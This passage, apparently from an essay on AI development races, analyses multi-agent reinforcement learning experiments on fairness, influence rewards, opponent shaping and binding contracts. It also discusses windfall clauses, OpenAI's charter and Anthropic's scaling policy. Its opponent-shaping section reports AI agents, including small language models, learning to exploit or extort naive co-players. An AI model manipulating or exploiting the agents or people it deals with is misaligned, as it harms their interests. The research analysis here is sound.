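But envy doesn't always help the group. Hughes and colleagues also put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents ignored the button, since it gained them nothing, but envious agents pressed it. Envy helped in Harvest only because the agents that were ahead tended to be the ones overharvesting.

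### Later tests

Later studies have found inequity aversion less reliable. Mohamed and colleagues gave the formula from Hughes and colleagues to seven agents in Harvest, and the group's return fell to −1,935, equivalent to eating nothing and being fined 38 times. In Cleanup, agents with strong guilt stopped eating altogether. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat.

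Mohamed and colleagues corrected this by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group produced only about 12% less than the most productive group, which was also the most unequal. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimates misled them and cooperation collapsed.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), a pair of inequity-averse agents collected 0.43 apples per step in Harvest, fewer than the 0.49 that a selfish pair collected. This comparison used a single random seed, so the difference could be chance. But the selfish pair also scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, which suggests that inequity aversion had almost nothing to correct. Agents can ruin an orchard while earning nearly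 equal amounts. Agents that valued each other's rewards as well as equality collected 0.72 apples per step.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform populations with mixed ones. They described how rewards are divided by an angle,

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward),

and penalised each agent in proportion to the difference between this angle and its own target. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with 45° wants equal rewards, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. Their version of Harvest had separate patches of apples.

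| Population | Group return in Harvest | Group return in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All equality-seeking (45°) | 666 | 1 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The equality-seeking agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup, where members of a group that never cleans are equally poor. Altruistic agents did better, but a few of them collected most of the apples while the rest worked. The mixed populations with an average of 75° earned the most in Cleanup, and in both games they shared rewards far more equally than the altruists.

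McKee and colleagues attribute this success to diversity. But they didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the high average might explain it just as well. When they compared mixed populations, a wider spread had some benefit in Harvest if the average was high, but no clear benefit in Cleanup.

All these agents had equal abilities, unlike the developers in a race. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave five of ten agents in Harvest 0.5 points per apple and the other five 1.5. With Hughes and colleagues' formula, the low earners stopped moving and left the orchard to the high earners. With McKee and colleagues' angles, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, because this narrowed the gap. Cooperation improved when Demir and colleagues compared each agent's smoothed reward with its own highest and lowest so far, instead of directly with other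 agents' rewards. Like the low earners who used their beams, a developer that is behind may try to hold back a leader that has done nothing wrong, unless both accept that the leader's advantage is fair.

Researchers can also give agents an equivalent of guilt about exposing others to risk, which is closer to the problem in a development race. In Mehta and Shah's *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), two agents took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery that affected both. Selfish agents chose the safe payoff 10% of the time. With a penalty for lotteries that left the partner worse off than average, agents chose it 46% of the time, close to the 48% rate among human volunteers. Mehta and Shah based the size of the penalty on the volunteers' reported happiness, but their estimate of 1.118 had a standard error of 7.39, so the close match with human behaviour could be luck. The experiment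 still shows that such a penalty can make agents more cautious.

### Guilt and envy between two developers

In the worked race game with L at zero, a Fast developer facing a Careful one expects 63 and its rival expects 10, a gap of 53. If each developer compares these expected payoffs, guilt lowers the Fast developer's utility to 63 − 53β. Once β exceeds about 0.25, this is less than the 50 it would get from being Careful, so mutual care is stable.

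But mutual racing is stable too. If both developers choose Fast, each expects 35, so neither is ahead and guilt has no effect. A developer that switches to Careful alone still loses 25 and falls behind, so envy lowers its utility further, to 10 − 53α. The gain from matching a Fast rival therefore rises from 25 to 25 + 53α.

| β | α | Gain from Fast against Careful | Gain from Fast against Fast | Confidence in the rival needed to be Careful |
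|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | 25 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 0 | −13.5 | 25 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | 25 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −13.5 | 51.5 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −13.5 | 78 | 85% |

Envy helps in Harvest because an agent that falls behind can fine those ahead of it. A developer that falls behind usually cannot fine its rivals, but it can speed up, and players who lag in race games tend to choose unsafe development. Letting developers punish one another would not fully solve this, because an envious developer would also want to punish a Careful rival that was ahead.

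One guilty developer can't make the race safe by itself, because its best reply to a selfish rival is still to go Fast. Guilty agents in Cleanup have the same weakness.

Guilt also works only if developers compare their chances of winning rather than their results. Even when both are Careful, one gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so a developer that felt guilty about unequal results would feel guilty after winning a fair race too. Mutual care would then be stable only if β exceeded 1, even without envy, and a developer with β above 1 would rather see the prize destroyed than win it.

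### Rules that narrow the gap

Laws and agreements can narrow the gap between winning and losing, although nobody can add a guilt term to a company or a state. Their effect depends on who receives what the winner gives up. The next table shows the worked game, with L at zero, when the winner must give up half the prize.

| Who gets half the prize | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it | 13 | 25 |
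| A cause that neither developer values | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| A cause that both value as much as their own profit | −7 | 11 |
| The loser | −13.5 | −1.5 |

Giving half the prize to a cause that neither developer cares about halves the stakes, but each developer still does better by going Fast. If both care about the cause, a disaster destroys something they would have valued whoever won, so the donation has the same effect as a larger L. Of the three options, only giving half the prize to the loser makes Careful dominant, because a Careful developer that loses the race still does well. The loser's share must be at least about 25% of the prize to remove greed and about 47% to remove fear.

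Both developers have to be bound, however. If only one promises half its prize to the other, the promise removes the other's greed but not the promiser's. The promiser still does better by going Fast, its rival then goes Fast too, and the promiser expects 17.5 instead of 35. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the other to promise first.

Owning part of a rival has a similar effect. Google, for example, holds a stake in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic won. In the worked game, a stake would have to exceed about a third to remove the holder's greed, and it would not remove the rival's.

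### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI is the windfall clause, an advance commitment by AI companies to donate part of any extremely large profits (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019, *The Windfall Clause*). A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

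O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. If the company had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the expected cost today would be about $650 million, not much more than the largest corporate donors already give.

This low cost makes the clause easier to sign but weakens its effect on a race. In the worked game, giving away 10% of the prize leaves greed at about 9 and fear at about 22, even if both developers value the cause as much as their own profit. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to help people who lose their jobs and to reduce inequality, so a weak effect on safety is not a failure by their standards.

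Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine whether a larger pledge would make a race safer. They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let d measure how bad donating the prize is compared with keeping it, from 0 if it is equally good to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

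(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

With public capabilities, maximum enmity and a lead of 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60% without a donation clause. If the winner must donate half the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk falls to 36%. Donating the whole prize would remove the risk, because no team would gain by beating the others. The same is true in the worked game if the developers value the cause at all.

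Companies might even want to pledge the entire prize. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, each team expects a payoff of only 0.29 from the race, largely because of the risk of disaster. Both would do better by signing the pledge if they valued the donation at more than 29% of the prize. Bova and colleagues find that teams become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. They assume that the clause takes effect only if everyone signs, so no team is bound unless its rivals are too.

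They also argue that the clause is credible, because teams that discover who is ahead seldom have a reason to abandon it. This argument applies during the race, when the clause protects the leader by making its rivals less desperate. After the race, the winner is already safe and gains nothing by paying. Both papers acknowledge that a company with profits that large might evade its commitments, and Bova and colleagues add that it could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If the developers in the worked game promise half the prize to the loser, they must believe the chance of payment is above 49% to remove greed and above 94% to remove fear. Swapping shares before the race would be more convincing than promising money afterwards.

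Another objection is that sharing reduces effort. If each developer gets half the prize whoever wins, a developer can build nothing and still collect its half. The race then resembles Cleanup, with each developer hoping that the other will do the work. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of Cleanup agents on the average of their two rewards, one agent did essentially all the cleaning in every trial. Sharing doesn't always reduce effort, since Guo and colleagues' Cleanup agents earned far more with a pooled reward than with individual ones. And if developers are moving too fast, some loss of effort is welcome. But sharing could also reduce effort on safety research, and companies that had agreed to share could fall behind those that had not.

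O'Keefe and colleagues address part of this problem by letting a company keep some of every additional dollar of profit, so it always gains by earning more. A company that pledges the entire prize keeps none of it, so the pledge that makes the race safest also discourages useful work the most.

No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists windfall-sharing among the policies for researchers to analyse. Companies already have to pay taxes, but that money goes to the government instead of the losing developer. In the worked game, a 21% tax, the US federal rate on corporate profits, would leave greed at about 10 and fear at about 20 if the developers placed no value on how the government spent the money.

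### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to stop competing

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it set a binding cap on its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and Microsoft holds 27%, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

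The cap would have limited investors' gains from winning, but it would not have given OpenAI's rivals anything. The Foundation's shares don't narrow the gap between OpenAI and its rivals either. They could pay for a great deal of charity, but they are worth most if OpenAI wins, so the Foundation has a financial interest in that outcome.

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further. It promises that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

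In the worked game, this would make the race safe, because a developer with no competitor does better by being Careful. The promise could also influence a rival earlier, because only a safety-conscious developer could expect OpenAI to withdraw. But the developer that withdraws gets nothing unless it values a safe outcome for its own sake or the other developer shares the prize. The promise is therefore closer to McKee and colleagues' altruism than to a preference for equality. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and safe enough to deserve its help.

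It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer do so under its new principles, but the original text was still on OpenAI's website in August. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists the promise among the safeguards that survived. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the charter, but this is weaker than requiring it to keep the promise.

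Another part of the restructuring agreements may matter more. It requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured. The requirement could give directors grounds to stop competing when continuing would be dangerous, even at a cost to shareholders. But they could also decide that humanity benefits most if OpenAI wins the race.

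OpenAI's recent statements suggest that it no longer favours stepping aside for another project. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, defends competition as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has argued for sharing the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", as Euronews reported. These arguments are a serious objection to OpenAI's old promise, since helping one project finish first could leave a single organisation in control. But giving many people access to AI doesn't narrow the gap between developers if the company that sells the access keeps most of the profit.

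### Sharing between states

No treaty requires states to share the gains from advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in passing that distributing a windfall across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much sharing might achieve. If an agreement between two equal states guaranteed the loser 70% of what the winner got, each state would pause if its rival did, even if a catastrophe were no worse than getting nothing. The threshold for pausing while the rival races would fall from 8.9 to about 2.

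States would find this much harder to arrange than companies would, partly because no court could force the winning state to pay. States can divide money or access to medicines, but a state that fears military domination may not accept these as compensation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial precedent, because it supports access to peaceful nuclear technology for states that give up nuclear weapons. But the same AI system might have both peaceful and military uses, so sharing the benefits could also mean sharing the military capability.

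Arms control more often aims for equal limits. Until February 2026, for example, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Unequal limits can cause resentment even when they reflect real differences between the parties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Demir and colleagues' solution, which judges each agent against its own potential, would face the same difficulty because rival states would have to agree on each state's potential.

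Equal capability could also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. An agreement that helped a laggard catch up completely, without limiting either side's speed, would therefore reduce the leader's safety level to zero.

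## Rewards for influencing others

Inequity-averse agents have to know what their peers earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for changing what other agents do, regardless of what those agents earn. The researchers expected this to help agents coordinate, since two agents can hardly coordinate if neither responds to the other.

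### How the reward works

Suppose an agent in Cleanup moves towards the apples while a neighbour watches. The agent's influence reward depends on how differently the neighbour would have behaved if the agent had done something else.

1. The neighbour's policy gives a probability for each of its possible next actions, given what the agent did.
2. The algorithm swaps in other actions the agent could have taken, leaves the rest of the situation unchanged, and works out the neighbour's probabilities for each one.
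3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to actions the agent was more likely to take. The average describes how the neighbour would behave if it took no notice of the agent.
4. The agent's reward is the gap between the neighbour's actual probabilities and this average.

For an agent that took action a, the gap is

c = Σ p(b | a) × ln[ p(b | a) / p(b) ],

where the sum runs over the neighbour's possible actions b, p(b | a) is the probability of b given a, and p(b) is the average. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With several neighbours, the agent gets the sum of their gaps. It then learns from a weighted total of this reward and its reward from the game.

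If the neighbour heads north with probability 0.9 when the agent moves and 0.1 when the agent stays put, and the agent does each half the time, the neighbour's average probability of heading north is 0.5. The agent's reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward is zero if the neighbour ignores the agent.

The average of c over the agent's own actions equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. This measures how much can be inferred about one agent's action from the other's. It is zero when the actions are independent and positive otherwise.

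### Movements, messages and predictions

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in three experiments, each with five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first, some agents, called influencers, moved first and earned the reward, and the others could see the influencers' actions before moving. The algorithm had direct access to the other agents' policies. Letting agents see one another's actions without rewarding influence helped a little, but adding the reward helped much more.

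In one Cleanup group, the single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about. An agent that couldn't see the apples could therefore tell from the influencer's movements whether there were any to collect. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees.

In the second experiment, agents could also send one another symbols with no fixed meaning. The influence reward affected only which symbols they sent, and they still chose their actions to earn apples. Agents that attended more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so the messages probably contained useful information. Sending misleading messages didn't benefit agents, because they met repeatedly and could learn to ignore an unreliable sender.

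In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to each other's policies. Each agent learned to predict the others' actions from what it saw, and used these predictions to estimate its influence on them.

| Agents | Group reward in Cleanup | Group reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
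| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat plain learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found. The scores also exclude Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to eat, because the orchard is easier to preserve with one fewer agent eating from it.

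Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) later reported less favourable results in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. In Cleanup, influence agents did only slightly better than plain learners, and about as well as agents rewarded for curiosity about their surroundings. But these agents trained for at most a million steps, while Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million just to phase in the reward. The comparison shows that the method learns slowly, but it is weak evidence of how well the method performs after longer training.

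### A rival that copies and a rival that exploits

Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. They also built a small test in which one agent could release another from a box. A selfish agent never did, while an agent with the influence reward did so in 88% of episodes. This does not necessarily mean that the reward favours helping, because locking a free agent in the box would also have changed that agent's behaviour a great deal.

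They argue that messages avoid the problem, because a listener responds only to information that helps it. But that information may hurt the sender. For example, a developer that truthfully announces a slowdown may be telling a rival that it has time to overtake.

In the worked race game, suppose a developer chooses Careful or Fast with equal probability, and its rival sees the choice before making its own. One rival copies the developer. Another does the opposite, going Fast to exploit a Careful developer and choosing Careful against a Fast one. In both cases, the developer's choice raises the probability of the rival's response from 0.5 to 1, so the influence reward is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. But the outcomes are quite different, as the table shows for L = 0.

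| Rival | Influence reward | Developer's average payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer | 0.69 | 42.5 | 15% |
| Does the opposite | 0.69 | 36.5 | 27% |
| Always Careful | 0 | 56.5 | 13.5% |
| Always Fast | 0 | 22.5 | 28.5% |

Influence therefore measures how much a rival's actions depend on the developer's, not whether the rival cooperates. A rival that is always Careful is the best one to have, but the developer earns no influence reward from it because nothing the developer does changes its actions.

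The reward also discourages reliability. If the developer is Careful nine times in ten and its rival copies it, each Careful choice brings an influence reward of only 0.11, while each Fast choice brings 2.3, because the rival's response to Fast is rarer. A developer that is always Careful gets no influence reward, even if its rival would copy anything it did.

Researchers have tried to make the reward more selective. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) contrasts a reward for mutual information with one for imitation. A reward for being imitated would distinguish the copying rival from the exploiting one, but it would be just as large if the rival copied Fast. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies influence by the reward of the agent being influenced. In the worked game, a Careful developer would receive 0.69 × 50 = 35 if its rival copied it and 0.69 × 63 = 44 if its rival exploited it, so the reward would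 be larger for being exploited.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for influencing others mainly when the team's prospects improve. It outperformed earlier methods by about 27% on average in one set of simulated tasks and 10% in another, based on the game StarCraft. But its agents share a team reward, which the algorithm uses to judge which influence is good. Rival developers have no such shared reward, and the people a disaster would harm aren't players.

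### Steering what others learn

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, criticise Jaques and colleagues' reward because it measures how much behaviour changes but not in what way. Their agents keep a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed them, and earn a reward for responding in kind. This is a form of opponent shaping, because it aims to teach the other agent that cooperating benefits it. While a developer was Careful, a rival that exploited it would build up a negative balance, but a rival that copied it would not.

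In opponent shaping, an agent tries to steer what others learn towards whatever raises its own return. The best-known method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Researchers in this area call an independent learner "naive". It adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is the other agent's policy. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

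V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the other agent to make in its next learning step. Since Δθ₂ depends partly on θ₁, the agent can act in ways that teach the other something useful to it.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. Two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. But the original LOLA method generally needs access to the other agent's policy and assumes the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped themselves.

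A shaper that meets a naive learner often exploits it. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a shaper that needs only its own experience and payoffs. By the end of 50 matches, its naive opponent was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in only 16.4%. When the shaper used its final policy from the start, the opponent cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the earlier cooperation had come from how the shaper's behaviour changed over time.

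A selfish shaper helps its partner when that is also the best way to help itself, so results depend heavily on the game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models to shape one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round, the shaper scored 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. In the Stag Hunt, both scored 3.96, up from 1.30 without shaping.

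Two shapers can also push each other into cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents that adapt to an opponent during a game. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, in which the opponent rewards them just enough to keep them cooperating while it takes most of the gains. When two such agents tried to extort each other, each made the other more cooperative. But they ended up defecting unless they also trained against many different fixed strategies and had to work out whom they were facing. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) likewise found that cooperation emerged in mixed groups of shapers and naive learners, while groups of only shapers remained in mutual defection.

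Developers have reason to be wary of shapers. In the worked game with L at zero, a selfish developer would most like to go Fast while its rival is Careful. So when a leading developer campaigns for stricter safety norms, its rivals may suspect it wants to slow them down. They would need evidence that the leader follows the norms itself.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has made influencing other AI companies part of its safety strategy, although nobody pays AI companies to influence one another. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic (2026) explains that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. A later version of the policy says Anthropic hoped to provide "a prototype for other companies".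 This strategy is closer to opponent shaping than to Jaques and colleagues' reward, because Anthropic wanted its rivals to change in a particular direction.

Other companies did adopt similar frameworks. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic takes some of the credit, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months and that some companies have also built filters similar to its own against biological weapons.

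Copying probably explains much of the frameworks' design. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and no law required a framework when the first ones appeared. It is harder to say how many companies would have published something without Anthropic's example. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul promises followed in May 2024. The Seoul promises can't be the whole explanation either, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks.

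Jaques and colleagues' algorithm can measure an agent's influence by replaying a moment with a different action. Nobody can replay 2023 without Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic has to estimate its influence from its own predictions, as the agents in the third experiment did. It also has an interest in believing that its influence was large.

Regulation has since made copying even harder to identify. California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require large developers to have frameworks of this kind, so a company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law. But Anthropic and GovAI's researchers both say that the voluntary frameworks helped shape these rules. If so, Anthropic's policy may have influenced reluctant companies through governments. That route depends less on rivals' goodwill, because a legal requirement is harder to ignore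 than a competitor's example.

### Looser frameworks

Companies have both loosened and extended their safety frameworks. The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover AI that could manipulate people on a large scale.

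In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Protecting its models from theft by the most capable states, previously a future commitment, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

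Version 3.0 kept Anthropic's safeguards and tightened some requirements. Anthropic must now report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. It also aims to have independent experts review these reports, although the policy requires this only in limited circumstances. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

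Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding similar reporting. That would also be influence, and Jaques and colleagues' formula would reward it as highly as the spread of the original policy. But the weakened pledges, like the spread of frameworks, don't prove that companies copied Anthropic. All four companies were under the same competitive pressure, and OpenAI's provision came before version 3.0.

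The revision also changed Anthropic's starting commitment. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now promises less, and will add the most demanding safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies make one developer's conduct depend on the other's, but two equally matched developers with the old policy would both begin with strong safeguards and keep them. With the new policy, each would wait for the other to add the most demanding safeguards first.

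### What rivals copy

Most of the safety measures that have spread so far slow development only a little. Publishing a framework, for example, takes some staff time. Anthropic says that it could maintain its current safeguards on its own, but might not be able to do the same with those that more capable models will need. Its new policy commits it to trying to match a rival's better safeguards, but only when the cost is comparable. So although the spread of frameworks is decent evidence that companies copy easy precautions, it is weak evidence that they would copy one that might lose them the race.

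In the worked game, a selfish developer with L at zero goes Fast whatever its rival does, so a good example has no effect. Copying is the best reply only when the game is a Stag Hunt. At L = 100, for example, a developer gains 14 by answering Careful with Careful and 22 by answering Fast with Fast. Developers that fear disaster this much could race to the top, but the same incentives would also lead them to copy a rival that goes Fast.

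Speed is also easier for rivals to see. A new model has a release date and test results that they can compare with their own, while much of the safety work behind it stays inside the company. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment suggests that one developer's speed already pushes others to keep up. The company believed that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, it would fall behind, lose the ability to do safety research, and leave less responsible developers in front.

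States have even less opportunity to copy each other's safety precautions. A government can read a rival's published rules and test its released models, but it may know almost nothing about the precautions in a secret military project, and it may not believe the rival's claims about them. If it hears that the project is moving quickly, it has a reason to speed up its own.

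## Binding contracts and agreements to slow down

A binding contract can change the payoffs of a developer that gains by going Fast whatever its rival does, whereas a good example has no effect on such a developer. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), simulated agents can make such contracts before a game begins. One agent proposes payments that depend on how the agents behave. If every other agent accepts, the payments happen automatically throughout the game. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

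Under a contract of this kind, agents can still act as they like, but the transfers of reward it specifies become part of their rewards, so they can't break the contract. Whatever one agent gives up, the others receive, so the group doesn't lose reward as it does when agents in Harvest fine one another.

### A payment of 1.5

Christoffersen and colleagues begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects must pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

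| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff without the contract | Own payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

A player who defects gains 1 without the contract, whatever the other player does, but loses 0.5 with it. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the dominant strategy.

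Two selfish players would sign the contract, because they expect to lose 2 each without it and only 1 each with it. The proposer can also charge the other player almost 1 for signing, since that player would still lose slightly less than if it refused. This payment reduces the proposer's own loss to almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain from the contract can go to the proposer.

The payments work only because the players commit to them beforehand. In an alternative called gifting, a player can give another some of its reward at any time but doesn't commit to doing so. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria. Once one player has cooperated, a gift from the other only lowers the giver's own reward. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, and the other, expecting this, defects.

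Earlier researchers had let agents commit to actions instead of payments. An agent makes such a commitment only if it benefits in the original game, so no agent in Cleanup would promise to clean the river while the others ate. Under a contract, the others can pay an agent to clean.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to any Markov game in which agents can observe the full state and one agent can propose a wide enough range of contracts. In these games, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total reward it could achieve. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy alone, starting from any state of the game. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to stop cleaning when a contract has made cleaning worthwhile.

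Let W be the highest possible total reward, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get without a contract. The proof has four steps.

1. Agent j vetoes any contract that gives it less than Vⱼ. The proposer can therefore get at most W minus the sum of the other agents' Vⱼ.
2. The proposer can reach this maximum. It offers a contract under which any agent that departs from the best joint plan pays R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward available in one step. No agent could earn more than that in the whole game, so none departs. Payments on signing then leave each of the others with exactly Vⱼ.
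3. An agent offered exactly Vⱼ might still refuse, since it gains nothing by accepting. But the proposer could win it over with a tiny extra amount, ε. If agents accepted only when ε was above zero, the proposer could always do better by making ε smaller and would never have a best offer. Refusal therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.
4. A contract that leads to a total below W leaves less to share. The proposer can't reach its maximum with such a contract unless another agent gets less than Vⱼ, and that agent would veto it.

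If an agent can eat at most one apple per step and γ is 0.99, the payment in the second step is 100 apples.

The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. In general, the contract has to account for everything every agent does. The contract can be much simpler if deviations are detectable, meaning that the next state of the game shows whether an agent departed from the plan, and which one. A state that can follow a breach by one agent must not be able to follow a breach by another agent or compliance by everyone.

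Payments also have to exceed any gain from departing from the plan, and someone has to collect them without fail. Unanimous consent matters because one agent's refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so no agent can stay out while others are bound.

The result can fail if more than one agent makes proposals. A proposer's share depends on what the others would get without its contract, so an agent may use an early contract to strengthen its position in later bargaining, even if this leaves the group worse off. In Christoffersen and colleagues' example, a player keeps the right to propose only while the pair plays a wasteful combination of moves. That player's best contract requires those moves, and the pair loses 3 per round instead of 2.

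### Contracts in Harvest and Cleanup

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in both grid games. They fixed the form of the contract and let the agents agree only on the size of the transfer. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby lost up to 10 points, which were divided equally among the other agents. In Cleanup, an agent received up to 0.2 points from the other agents, taken jointly, for each piece of waste it removed.

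Early in training, agents don't know how to behave under a contract, so they misjudge what it is worth. The researchers therefore trained them in two stages. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts. Their behaviour was then fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, ordinary training was good enough for two agents but much less effective for four or eight, which needed the two-stage method.

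With that method, contracts beat both selfish learning and gifting in every case except Harvest with two agents. There, selfish agents earned the most, because two agents on a wide map hardly get in each other's way and so have little dilemma to solve. In every other case, the agents with contracts did at least as well as a single program that controlled everyone to maximise total reward. But that program was often a weak comparison, because the number of combined moves it had to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents, and it often learned badly as a result.

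The experiments are good evidence that selfish learners can find useful contracts when someone has already identified which behavior the contract should target. The researchers knew that eating the last few apples caused the damage, so the agents only had to agree on the size of the penalty. AI developers would also have to agree on what counts as unsafe development.

### A contract between two developers

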